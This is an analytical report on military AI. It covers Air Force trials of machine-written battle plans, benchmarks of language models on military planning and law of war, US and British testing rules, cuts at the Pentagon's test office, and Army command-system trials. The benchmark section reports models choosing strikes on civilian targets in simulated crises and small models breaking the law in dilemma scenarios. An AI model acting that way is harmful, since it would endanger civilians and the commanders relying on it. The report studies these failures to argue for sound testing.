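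Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI. As Axios summarises it, the bill might not have protected the school. If the site came from the old list, the requirement would not have applied, because the target was not AI-generated. If Maven generated the target, a commander could have verified it against MIDB, which is not AI and contained the error. A rule requiring a recent source independent of the original entry would work better, whether a person or a model had proposed the target.

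None of these measures would show commanders what went wrong after a strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues for a required pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. Pausing a whole campaign would be hard to sustain during a war, but a narrower pause is easier to defend. After Minab, Central Command could have suspended strikes only on targets with equally old records until analysts had rechecked them. CNN's source said that officials knew within days that they had used "obviously old info", so they had enough information to choose which targets to hold.

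## Air Force trials of machine-written battle plans

Even with a correct target record, a staff has to choose the aircraft, weapon and route for a strike, and arrange the tankers, jamming and surveillance to support it. These choices make up a course of action. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has tested software that proposes courses of action, in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH.

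The public results seem to conflict. In September 2025, a general said that the software produced plans quickly but that not all of them were workable. In January 2026, the Air Force reported that 97 per cent of one tool's plans were workable, about twice the rate for human crews.

### The experiments

In each experiment, several companies and a team of Air Force programmers write software alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. In the first round, the crews worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The Air Force divides command into 52 choices, and each of the 2025 rounds covered one small part of the process.

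| Experiment | Task | Crews alone | With software | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and permitted | Not published | Decisions seven times as fast, three times as many valid solutions | Error rate similar to the crews' |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Error rate similar to the crews' |
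| DASH-3, September 2025 | Write full courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | Best tool 97% viable, crews 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in a chain | 50 to 60 minutes per task | Five or six tasks in the same time | Analysis still under way |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions against targets and write courses of action | Not published | Not published | Not published |

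The MASH times are one officer's estimate, reported in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. He compared his team's speed using the software with its speed a week earlier, so some of the gain may have come from practice. MASH also linked tools from different companies, so an error in identifying an object could carry over into the choice of weapon and the final plan.

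### Why the two accounts differ

Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that runs DASH, described DASH-2 at a conference while DASH-3 was under way. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes him as saying that some plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example was software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking cloudy weather into account. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he called such errors subtle and blamed them on the developers having only two weeks to write the code.

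The official figures for DASH-2 support him. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that about 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and that one correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. It also describes the software as about as accurate as the crews, who made mistakes too.

The 97 per cent figure comes from DASH-3, which Henley (2026) describes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. DASH-3 used a different task, and the developers had more time to learn, since many of the same companies took part in both rounds. The figure also describes only the best of the tools, while General Claude was speaking about the software in general. The two accounts are therefore compatible, but they don't show how much the software improved between July and September, because the Air Force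 has not published its scoring criteria for either round.

The improvement is especially hard to judge because the simulation could not fully represent weather. The organisers of DASH-3 added effects such as closed airfields by hand. A tool could have scored 97 per cent without having to decide whether an infrared sensor would work through cloud, the weakness General Claude had described.

### What 97 per cent against 48 per cent means

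The Air Force judged the plans itself. Its Advanced Battle Management System team led DASH-3 and is also developing the network that such tools would join, so it has an interest in good results. The published accounts don't name the judges or reveal whether they knew which plans came from software.

Reporting only the best tool also makes the software look better than it is. If each of the seven teams' tools produced viable plans 90 per cent of the time, and the judges scored 30 plans from each, the best score would average about 97 per cent by luck alone. That effect is much too small to explain a lead of 49 percentage points over the crews, but it is a reason not to expect 97 per cent again.

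The crews also faced unusually hard conditions. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, described them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most participants knew air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people forgot under pressure but the best software retained.

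Before the test, the developers of the winning tool put all of that material into a consistent format, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance. In war, reports arrive in many formats, and nobody may have time to tidy them. The result is good evidence that software can beat hurried people on unfamiliar problems when its data is clean, but much weaker evidence of how it would compare with an experienced staff doing its usual work, or how it would perform on raw messages.

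Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. A lieutenant who took part called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point.

### How a language model writes a plan

The Air Force has not published the tools' designs. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, which suggests that they worked systematically through combinations of weapons and aircraft. But Ohlund discussed the risks of large language models, so some of the DASH-3 tools probably used them.

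A language model writes a plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers give it the orders, intelligence reports and list of available forces as text. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. It can work out fuel or distances as it writes, but it may skip these calculations or get them wrong unless developers connect a separate program to check them.

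This explains several of its failures. If the documents omit a missile's range, the model may make up a plausible number, an error known as hallucination. If the weather forecast is in one document and the weapon's sensor type in another, the model may write a plan that looks sensible but doesn't account for how the weather affects the sensor. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3, but its published results don't include how many plans it checked or how it checked them.

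One remedy is retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in trusted documents and adds them to the model's instructions. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built such a system for the Brazilian Air Force, to run on an offline laptop. It cuts manuals into overlapping pieces, finds the 20 that best match a question, ranks them again and gives the model no more than five. Retrieval makes answers easier to trace, but the model has to answer without the crucial passage if it is not among those five.

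Dantas and colleagues gave the system and four military image analysts the same ten multiple-choice questions about a manual for identifying radars and other electronic targets. Three analysts answered all ten correctly and the fourth got eight. The system got eight, matching only the lowest human score, though the paper's summary describes this as matching the human score. A score of eight out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy of between 44 and 97 per cent.

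The system finished in 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, while the analysts averaged 26.5. When it also had to justify its choices, as an analyst checking them would want, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, also scored differently under different instructions, getting five answers right when it had to give reasons and seven when it gave only letters. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in a written justification can lead the model to a wrong answer. But they also changed a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens, so the instructions may not be the cause, and a difference of two questions could be chance. The analysts have not yet used the system in their own work, so the pilot study cannot show whether it helps them.

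### Gaps that fluent text hides

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* divides military planning into four stages: analysing the mission, developing courses of action, testing them in wargames and choosing one. DASH-3 focused on the second stage. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on the first stage, in which a staff works out what it must do, what it may not do and what it still needs to know.

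The test used ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and sometimes contradictory documents. For each crisis, a model had to turn the documents into a brief of at most 3,000 words. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items covering points a good brief should contain and mistakes it should avoid. In one crisis, the United States protects Cuban civilians while its staff also plans for a regime change that its leaders have not yet ordered. The brief has to point out the tension between the two tasks and keep them separate. It fails that item if it merges regime change into the protective operation.

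The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of sixteen models, briefs included 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 per cent of those that needed inference. The models did well on limits stated in the orders and badly on anticipating the decisions a commander would face later.

About 60 per cent of the missed points were plain omissions, and fewer than 2 per cent involved incorrect or unsupported content. An officer who checks such a brief for errors may find little to correct and still miss the most important gap. The word limit probably caused some omissions, since one scenario can have up to 170 items, and scores rose with length much more clearly when the researchers removed the limit. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, so nobody knows whether 62 per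 cent is better or worse than a human staff would do.

Invented facts could be more common than these results suggest. Another language model graded the briefs using the experts' items, without seeing the original documents, so it could detect mistakes the experts had listed but not made-up numbers they had not foreseen.

The benchmark gives each item a weight and scores a brief as follows:

score = (weight of points included − weight of mistakes made) / weight of all required points

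A critical point is worth 9, an important one 5 and a useful detail 2. A critical mistake subtracts 9 and a lesser one 5. Suppose a scenario requires ten critical and ten important points, worth 140 in total. A brief with eight of the critical points and four of the important ones earns 92 of that, for a score of 0.66. Two critical mistakes reduce the score to 0.53.

Every model averaged between three and five of the listed mistakes per brief, such as treating a moderately confident judgement about who was responsible for an attack as a confirmed fact. Models that made fewer mistakes did not always have better coverage. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, 3.1 per brief, but ranked fifth for coverage.

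Claude Fable 5.1 failed in another way. On two of the ten crises, its content filter cut off nine of its ten briefs mid-sentence, without a refusal message. In a long document, hurried staff might mistake the cut-off text for a complete brief.

### Tests of legal judgement

A complete and workable plan can still be illegal. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three older models in 30 simulated crises each. In each crisis, one model ran all six imaginary countries, choosing up to three actions per country in each of 14 turns. The 30 available actions included diplomacy and strikes on military sites, sites with both civilian and military uses, and purely civilian targets such as hospitals.

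| Model | Crises with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 |

Each crisis contained 252 choices if the countries used all of them. On that assumption, civilian strikes made up about 1.4 per cent of Llama's choices and 0.4 per cent of Gemini's, compared with 17 per cent if they had chosen at random. The models clearly avoided civilian targets, but not reliably enough for a task in which even one such strike is a crime.

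The expected number of civilian deaths per strike on civilian and dual-use sites also rose as the crises went on, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after one answer would have missed this increase. The exact figures depend heavily on the study's design. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and Drinkall had no human players for comparison.

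The test also used correct labels for every target. A model that refused to choose "civilian hospital" from a list could still recommend the school in Minab as a target if a database labelled it a naval facility.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with less reliable information. Its 136 scenarios were based on wars since 1945, with identifying names removed. Some versions left out between 20 and 80 per cent of the tactical information, and others added contradictory reports. Performance fell sharply as more information was left out. Small models designed for portable computers broke the law in nearly 70 per cent of the legal tests, while the best commercial models mostly complied.

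The 70 per cent figure would not apply to ordinary use, because Li and colleagues built the scenarios around dilemmas such as human shields and protected sites. It is still a serious warning for forces that need models to run offline, as the Brazilian system does. Compressing a model to fit on a smaller computer also made its decisions much worse.

In WARBENCH, asking the models to reason step by step reduced violations, whereas the small Brazilian model scored lower when it had to justify its answers. The WARBENCH result deserves more weight because it is based on 136 scenarios, while the Brazilian model's test had only ten questions. Still, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may depend on the model and the task.

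### What a sound test of a plan would need

A simulator can check without expert opinion whether a plan gives aircraft enough fuel, whether a weapon can reach its target and whether its sensor works in the forecast weather. It is harder to judge whether the plan is wise. Even with written criteria to follow, four planners who graded a sample of the MA-Bench results agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

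Several judges from outside the programme should therefore grade each plan against criteria fixed in advance, without knowing who or what wrote it. They should compare plans from crews, from software and from crews using software, since the last group is closest to how the military intends to work. The problems should also be new to the developers. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the companies in DASH-2 refined their tools during 45-minute simulations, often with battle managers sitting beside them. Although this is a good way to build software, it is a poor test of how the software handles surprises.

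Expert ratings of single answers are easier to collect but less informative, because a pilot can judge from an answer whether the advice sounds right but not whether it would work in combat. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots rated 15 answers about tactics on a five-point scale. On one question, the three models tested averaged between 4.0 and 4.7.

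Time limits should cover checking plans as well as writing them. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, reviewing ten plans that software wrote in eight seconds takes 20 minutes, longer than the DASH-2 crews took to write three of their own. Checking only the top three takes six minutes, which is a useful saving if the software ranks them well. Testers should therefore score the top-ranked plans and the one the crew chooses, because an average over all 6,000 plans would mostly reflect ones that nobody reads.

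Testing against an enemy that reacts can expose plans that work only if the other side does what the planner expects. A bomber route may avoid every known missile battery and still fail once the enemy moves one. *AdvPlan-Bench* (2026) tests planning software against an opponent, but its scenarios are synthetic, and its developers have not yet added live language models or had experts validate it. The July 2026 DASH moved toward this kind of testing by changing the rules of engagement during the simulation and drawing on game theory, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Ideally, experienced officers would play the enemy and try to exploit each plan, including any tendency of the software to choose the same kind of route.

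Testers also need to examine the worst plans. Suppose two tools each produce 97 viable plans out of 100. One tool's three failures each waste a flight, while the other's send a tanker and its crew within range of enemy missiles. Both tools have the same success rate, but the second is more dangerous. The Air Force has not published what was wrong with the 3 per cent of the best tool's plans that were not viable in DASH-3.

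To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one plan in 100 is disastrous, testers would need to grade about 300 independent plans and find no disasters. Software can write 300 plans in minutes, but one judge spending ten minutes on each would need 50 hours to read them.

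## Official testing rules in the United States and Britain

A programme on a tight schedule will rarely pay for 50 hours of expert grading unless a rule requires it. The main US rules for testing AI-enabled systems took effect together in December 2024. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) covers operational tests of nearly everything the Pentagon buys and replaces the operational-test rules in Instruction 5000.89. Manual 5000.101 adds procedures for AI.

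The Pentagon also publishes advice that programmes do not have to follow. Its February 2025 guidebook helps government teams plan developmental tests. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has test frameworks that cover the model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and its performance in operations.

| Document | Status | Who tests | When | On what data | With which users |
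|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidebook (2025) | Advice | Government developmental test teams | From early prototypes onwards | The training data, then the models and the system | Operators, in early tests of how people and software work together |
| Manual 5000.101 | Binding | Each service's operational test agency | During development and after fielding | A dataset the developers have never seen | The intended users |
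| Instruction 5000.98 | Binding | The same agencies | As the system matures, including a dedicated operational test | New results, plus suitable ones from earlier tests and exercises | Trained operators in realistic conditions |

Both binding documents appear to still be in force, but they may change soon. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the tests that the armed services run and reports on them to Congress. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E promises an overhaul of test policies and manuals.

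The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI until test procedures mature. This leaves a large gap, which includes the language models that speed up Maven's targeting. The parent instruction still requires an operational test of the system that uses such a model, but testers have no AI-specific procedure to follow. The guidebook also leaves generative AI to a later edition. The manual's guidance does include planning for hallucinations, even though these are mainly a problem of the models it excludes.

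### Following one tool through the rules

Suppose the US Army buys a tool that finds missile launchers in drone video and marks them on a brigade's map. The manual requires the programme to sort its images into four sets before anyone tests the model. Developers train the model on one set and tune its settings on a second. They share a third with the testers so that both sides can compare scores on the same examples, and the testers keep the fourth to themselves.

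The hidden set must allow for faulty inputs, and testers may enlarge it over time. It may include artificial images, which are cheap to make but can lack the glare and dirt of real ones. The Department of Defense also suggests measuring how much the test images differ from the training images and how closely they match the places where forces will use the system. Such a measure could have helped the Air Force foresee the problem with the model that lost its accuracy when the viewing angle changed.

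Testers need to see the training data to make that comparison, but a supplier may regard the data as a trade secret. The manual therefore tells testers to help write the contract so that it gives them access to the data, the model and the developer's methods. If the Army signs without those terms, it may have to buy the access later or test without it.

In the model test, the hidden set contains 500 images of launchers, 60 of them in snow. The model finds 400 (80 per cent), but only 42 of the 60 in snow (70 per cent). The manual sets no pass mark, and each programme defines the performance it needs. A rate of 80 per cent might be enough for deciding where to send a second drone but far too low for declaring a road free of launchers.

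The next stage is integration. Engineers may have to compress the model to fit on a computer in a vehicle, and the manual requires testers to consider how compression affects its performance. If the tool also contains a tracker and a translation model, testers have to assess each model separately and all of them together. This stage should reveal stale positions and double-counted sightings, which a test on still images cannot show. Testers can mix real vehicles with simulated ones to create more traffic than a training range can hold.

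The Army's operational test agency then gives the tool to a trained brigade staff. Instruction 5000.98 requires realistic threats, including cyberattack and jamming where relevant. Under the manual, testers also examine whether the staff can predict what the software will do, even outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they notice when it behaves strangely and can react in time. The watch team on USS Gettysburg did not know that its identification system was failing. Testers could measure these abilities by freezing the drone's feed without warning and timing how long the staff takes to stop trusting the map.

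After a system is fielded, the manual calls for monitoring that detects changes in the incoming data, support for automatic alerts, and a way to return to an earlier version. Suppose 80 per cent of the tool's alerts were correct in testing, but only 70 per cent are correct in the field. Analysts who check 110 randomly chosen alerts have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. At 20 checks a day, that takes less than a week.

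Missed launchers are much harder to monitor because they produce no alert. If one in every 1,000 unflagged images contains a launcher, analysts would have to search about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A unit could instead occasionally drive a decoy launcher past its own drone and check whether it appears on the map.

### What happens after an update

The manual does not require a new operational test for every new version of a model. The test plan must record how often developers retrain the model and what checks follow, and the programme manager sets the criteria that trigger further operational testing. This flexibility is sensible, since Maven's suppliers sometimes retrained models overnight during the war in Ukraine and a brigade cannot hold an exercise after every update. But it also lets the programme manager, who is responsible for the schedule, decide which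 changes are large enough to delay it.

An update can also raise a model's total score while making it worse in some conditions. Suppose a new version of the launcher model finds 425 of the 500 launchers in the hidden set, up from 400, but only 30 of the 60 in snow, down from 42. The update would pass a rule based only on the total, even if the model were about to be used in a winter campaign.

Workable rules for retesting might require an automatic overnight test on stored images after every retraining, with separate results for each season and sensor. They might also require a new test with a crew when the display changes, when the software begins to recommend actions as well as mark objects, or when a different kind of unit starts using it. These changes affect what people do with the output, which the automatic test cannot measure.

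### Where a programme can skip a stage

Instruction 5000.98 sets out separate test procedures for six ways of acquiring systems and services. One, the software pathway, is for programmes that release new versions frequently. Testing can keep up with such releases, but some programmes postpone operational testing while still releasing the software to users.

The US Air Force, for example, has been deploying new software called Block 20 in stages to its air operations centres, which plan and direct air campaigns. By the end of September 2025 it had run no operational test of Block 20, because it was waiting for the software to mature. DOT&E therefore had too little data to say whether the software worked. Immaturity is a weak reason to delay testing once operational centres have the software, though it makes sense for a laboratory prototype.

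Another Air Force programme, Cloud-Based Command and Control, did better. It merges data into one air picture for the headquarters that defend North American airspace. The Air Force tested eight releases from June 2023, with operational testers watching. It ran the first operational assessment on the ninth release in September 2025, about a year late because the software had not been ready.

Urgent purchases can move even faster. Testers may run a "quick reaction assessment" in place of a full operational test. When a service deploys a system before testing is complete, DOT&E can write an early fielding report on what is known so far. It issued seven such reports in fiscal 2025. Sometimes a system is deployed before DOT&E begins overseeing it. In February 2024 the Army sent four prototype laser-armed air-defence vehicles overseas, and DOT&E added the programme to its oversight list the following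 month.

The Pentagon also uses the middle tier of acquisition for rapid prototyping and fielding. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Its staff told auditors they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. The published findings do not name a programme where this happened.

Early release can be justified, because a unit under attack may be better off with a half-tested map than with none, especially if it can compare the map with its old tools. But the "temporary" version may spread to other units before anyone runs the missing test. An approval that expired after six months, or covered only the first unit, would reduce that risk.

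### Does the autonomous-weapons directive apply?

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires rigorous testing of weapons with autonomous functions and, for some of them, approval by senior officials. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected but may find, track and rank possible targets for the operator. A Patriot battery's classification software would therefore come under the directive even when a soldier decides whether to fire.

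Maven, by contrast, passes targets to people, who then send an aircraft or a missile. The directive governs weapon systems, so it does not clearly cover a separate tool like this, even if the tool chose the target and the officer merely agreed. Manual 5000.101 does not resolve this, because it requires testers to satisfy the directive only "when applicable".

The same vision model could thus face stricter rules inside a missile launcher than on a headquarters computer. The distinction is reasonable because a launcher can fire within seconds, while a headquarters normally has more time. But a headquarters would lose much of that extra time if it had only 72 seconds per decision, the pace the Army hoped to reach with Maven.

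### Cuts at the test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in testing or in combat. The services run their own operational tests, but DOT&E approves the test plans for programmes on its oversight list, observes many of their trials and reports the results independently.

On 27 May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff and drop work the law did not require. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, civilian positions fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Hegseth estimated that the reorganisation would save $300 million a year. He argued that redundant work in the office was slowing the delivery of weapons to the forces.

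The list of programmes under oversight also shrank, from 265 to 173, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Senator Warren's office (2026). Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the order, but DOT&E's report gives that figure for 30 September 2025, four months after it. Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight.

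Even with the shorter list, the workload rose from about 2.5 programmes per civilian in post to nearly six. This measure is rough because the staff figures include administrators and leave out military personnel.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, examined the effects of the reorganisation. It found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Officers who follow individual programmes had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. A halt in work under a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and they had less office space secured for classified work. The officers warned that forces could receive weapons with undocumented faults.

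Much of this evidence comes from people whose office had just lost most of its staff, so they have an interest in showing that the cuts did harm. But DOT&E's annual report gives a concrete example. In the summer of 2025 the military tested a set of applications for recording the care of wounded soldiers. DOT&E commented on early drafts of the test plan, but after the restructuring it had too few staff to approve the final version or observe the test. An earlier assessment had found faults in the same applications that could endanger patients.

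The Pentagon's argument would be stronger if it had shown which work was redundant. The lawmakers wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had still given them no analysis to justify the cuts. Some duplication probably existed, since the services already have test agencies. However, those agencies belong to the organisations that want the weapons, and DOT&E mainly adds a second opinion from outside those organisations.

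The lawmakers also complained that the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website by the end of July. Without the reports, outsiders are much less likely to learn whether a system passed its tests.

### Was Maven independently tested?

DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, contains no evidence that the office had evaluated Maven. The system does not appear on the public oversight list or in the tables of completed reports and approved test plans. Maven seems to meet at least one criterion for the list, which is that the equipment provides a critical warfighting capability.

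The developers, the AI office or the commands that use Maven may still have run their own tests, and a public report may leave out classified work. But neither Congress nor the public has an independent assessment of Maven from the office set up to provide one. The Pentagon did not order Maven to become a program of record until March 2026, so a later list may include it.

DOT&E did follow several systems that produce a shared picture for commanders.

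| System | Purpose | Independent testing by September 2025 | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Command and Control System – Joint | The main shared picture for US joint forces | Tests of new versions at two Pacific commands, after release | None yet on the current version |
| Medical Common Operating Picture | Medical units, supplies and treatment sites | Full operational test in November 2023 | Not effective and not suitable |
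| Cloud-Based Command and Control | Air picture for North American air defence | First operational assessment | Report due in early 2026 |
| Air operations centre software, Block 20 | Planning and directing air campaigns | No operational test | Too little data |
| TITAN | Ground station for intelligence and targeting | Test strategy approved | None |

The medical system was supposed to show commanders which medical units were ready and what supplies they had. Independent testers found that it did not accurately display data from other systems, so users had to open those systems to get correct information. Forward units did not enter their data consistently, and some could not connect at all. By the time of the annual report, most combatant commands had the classified version.

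DOT&E published that verdict in May 2025, about 18 months after the test. By then the programme had added automatic data sources and an unclassified version that more units could use, so the verdict describes an older system. The delay weakens the case for traditional testing, because a report this late cannot help a commander decide whether to trust the current map.

The test environment for the joint command system does not reproduce the way each command sets up the software, so testers also visit users after a release. They tested two versions with real data and ordinary operators at Army and Marine headquarters in the Pacific. But each site decides when to upgrade, so two headquarters can be using different versions at the same time. The Pentagon also postponed the cyber tests planned for 2025 because the command chosen to host them was unavailable.

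Across all types of equipment, DOT&E judged 16 of 26 tests adequate in fiscal 2025, six partly adequate and four inadequate. Of the 11 systems it could assess, it rated four (36 per cent) operationally effective, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. With so few systems, a result that low would occur about one time in five even if nothing had changed, so it is poor evidence that weapons are getting worse.

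DOT&E stopped overseeing the Army's existing command-post map in July 2025, after the programme completed its planned tests. The Army's new command system, which soldiers have been trying out in exercises, is not on the oversight list.

### The demand for speed

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for much faster adoption, with a target of putting the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. In it, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI.

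Thirty days is enough for some tests. A prepared team could run a new model on a hidden dataset in a day and check its connections to other software within a week or two. It would be much harder to find a free brigade staff, train it and watch it work long enough to see rare errors. Programme managers who have to meet the thirty-day target will therefore be tempted to keep the model test and drop the crew test, although many of the failures in earlier cases involved crews.

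The power to waive rules matters because awareness software is often covered by Manual 5000.101, which is Pentagon policy, rather than by the law that requires major weapons to be tested before full production. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier and classified programmes as well as major ones.

Testing can be faster without being cut back. DOT&E wants to combine contractor, developmental and operational tests, and to build diagnostics into software to reveal faults early. The guidebook also calls for testers to be involved from the start of development, when faults are cheaper to fix. In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for most of its weapons spending largely did not require testers to be involved that early. By August 2026 the Pentagon had acted on none of the audit's 13 recommendations, according to the lawmakers' letter.

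In a combined test, the developer and the operational testers may overlook the same fault if the developer designs the trial and collects the data they both use. Hiding some data and scenarios from the developer would preserve much of the operational testers' independence and add little time.

### Britain's named officers and safety cases

Britain's rules put more emphasis on who is answerable for a system. The Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout British defence, including decision-support tools that are separate from weapons. Its five principles cover the effect on people, human responsibility, understanding of the system, reducing bias and harm, and reliability.

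Each defence organisation must name a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for applying the rules there. Project teams assess the ethical risk of what they are building, and riskier projects need more senior approval. A tool that sorts maintenance records would normally need less scrutiny than one that suggests targets. The risk level depends on the use as well as the software, so the same language model could be low-risk in one office and high-risk in another.

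Teams must also produce evidence that the system is dependable throughout its life. British defence has long used safety cases, a type of assurance case, for this purpose. For the launcher tool, the claim might be that a brigade can use the map to direct its drones in clear weather. The model's results, the latency measurements and the crew trial would support that claim, while the poor score in snow would limit it. If the brigade began choosing targets from the map, that use would need a new argument.

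The British approach has an advantage over a list of required tests, because a programme can complete every test on a list without showing that the results justify what commanders plan to do. It also gives investigators a named person to start with after an accident. But the senior officer belongs to the organisation that wants the system, and Britain has no close equivalent of DOT&E, which the law requires to report test results to Congress.

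There is little public evidence of how the AI rules work in practice, but safety cases have failed before. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work largely as paperwork. An AI safety case could fail in the same way if the people preparing it assumed that a widely used system must be reliable.

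## The US Army's new command system, tested with soldiers

The US Army has tested its new command system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), mainly by giving early versions to soldiers in exercises and revising the system between exercises. NGC2 is due to replace 13 older command systems, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. The Army has asked Congress for nearly $4 billion to develop and deliver it in fiscal 2027.

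### Four layers and one map

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes NGC2 as a stack of four layers. The transport layer is the radios and satellite links that carry information. The infrastructure layer provides computers and storage, in vehicles and in the cloud. The data layer gives all programs a common source of information, and the application layer contains the programs that soldiers use.

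*Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes how a forward observer's report reaches the artillery. If the observer enters an enemy vehicle on a tablet, a radio network carries the report to the division's main system, and software publishes it to the artillery's map and firing program. An officer then sends the mission to the guns and follows it on the screen. If the vehicle doesn't appear on the map, the cause could be a dead antenna, a full server, a badly translated record or an application that doesn't show that kind of report. The user would see the same empty patch of map in each case.

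Soldiers carry tablets that display friendly forces, vehicles and buildings in real time. The system behind the display has more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers, built around Lattice, a product of the defence company Anduril, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Some use AI to help recognise targets, predict what supplies a unit will need and plan missions. An Anduril executive told The Washington Times (2026) that AI also picks out the most relevant information. The Army does not appear to have published an error rate for any of these functions.

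### From a battalion to a division

The Army released few measurements from the trials. Most of the public evidence consists of remarks by soldiers, commanders and suppliers.

| Trial | Scale | Published measurements | What people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Convergence Capstone 5, March 2025 | A tank battalion, linked to higher headquarters | None | Faster messages, easier to use |
| Howitzer live fire, reported September 2025 | Gun crews | 26 missions fired | New software much faster than the old |
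| Ivy Sting 3, December 2025 | Guns taking orders from division headquarters | 11 of 13 critical objectives met | Strikes cleared in seconds, but some fire missions failed |
| Ivy Sting event, January–February 2026 | Parts of a division | None | Radio links resilient, but not fully stressed |
| Ivy Mass, May 2026 | Two brigades with support units | None | Units fought through cyberattacks and jamming |
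| Project Convergence Capstone 6, July 2026 | About 10,000 participants, over 90 technologies | None | Good location tracking, but overheating and lost connections |

The battalion trial took place at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. *'Really opened our eyes'* (Heininger, 2025) quotes soldiers who liked the system's speed and simplicity. Their comments could help designers, but an Army writer chose them, and the soldiers made them early in the experiment.

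Anduril then won a contract worth about $100 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. Lockheed Martin built a second prototype for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. In the howitzer trial, crews with Anduril's software fired beside crews with the old system, which is a good way to compare the two. But Anduril described one team as "struggling with delays" and the other as firing "in seconds", without giving times or showing where the rounds landed.

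Ivy Sting 3 was more revealing because the new artillery software could not process some of the fire missions, as The Washington Times (2025) reported from the site. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said the code had not been due until January. *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* (Walker, 2026) reports that soldiers used the software in another live-fire exercise in early February. The score of 11 out of 13 is harder to interpret because the Army did not publish the objectives or how much each one mattered.

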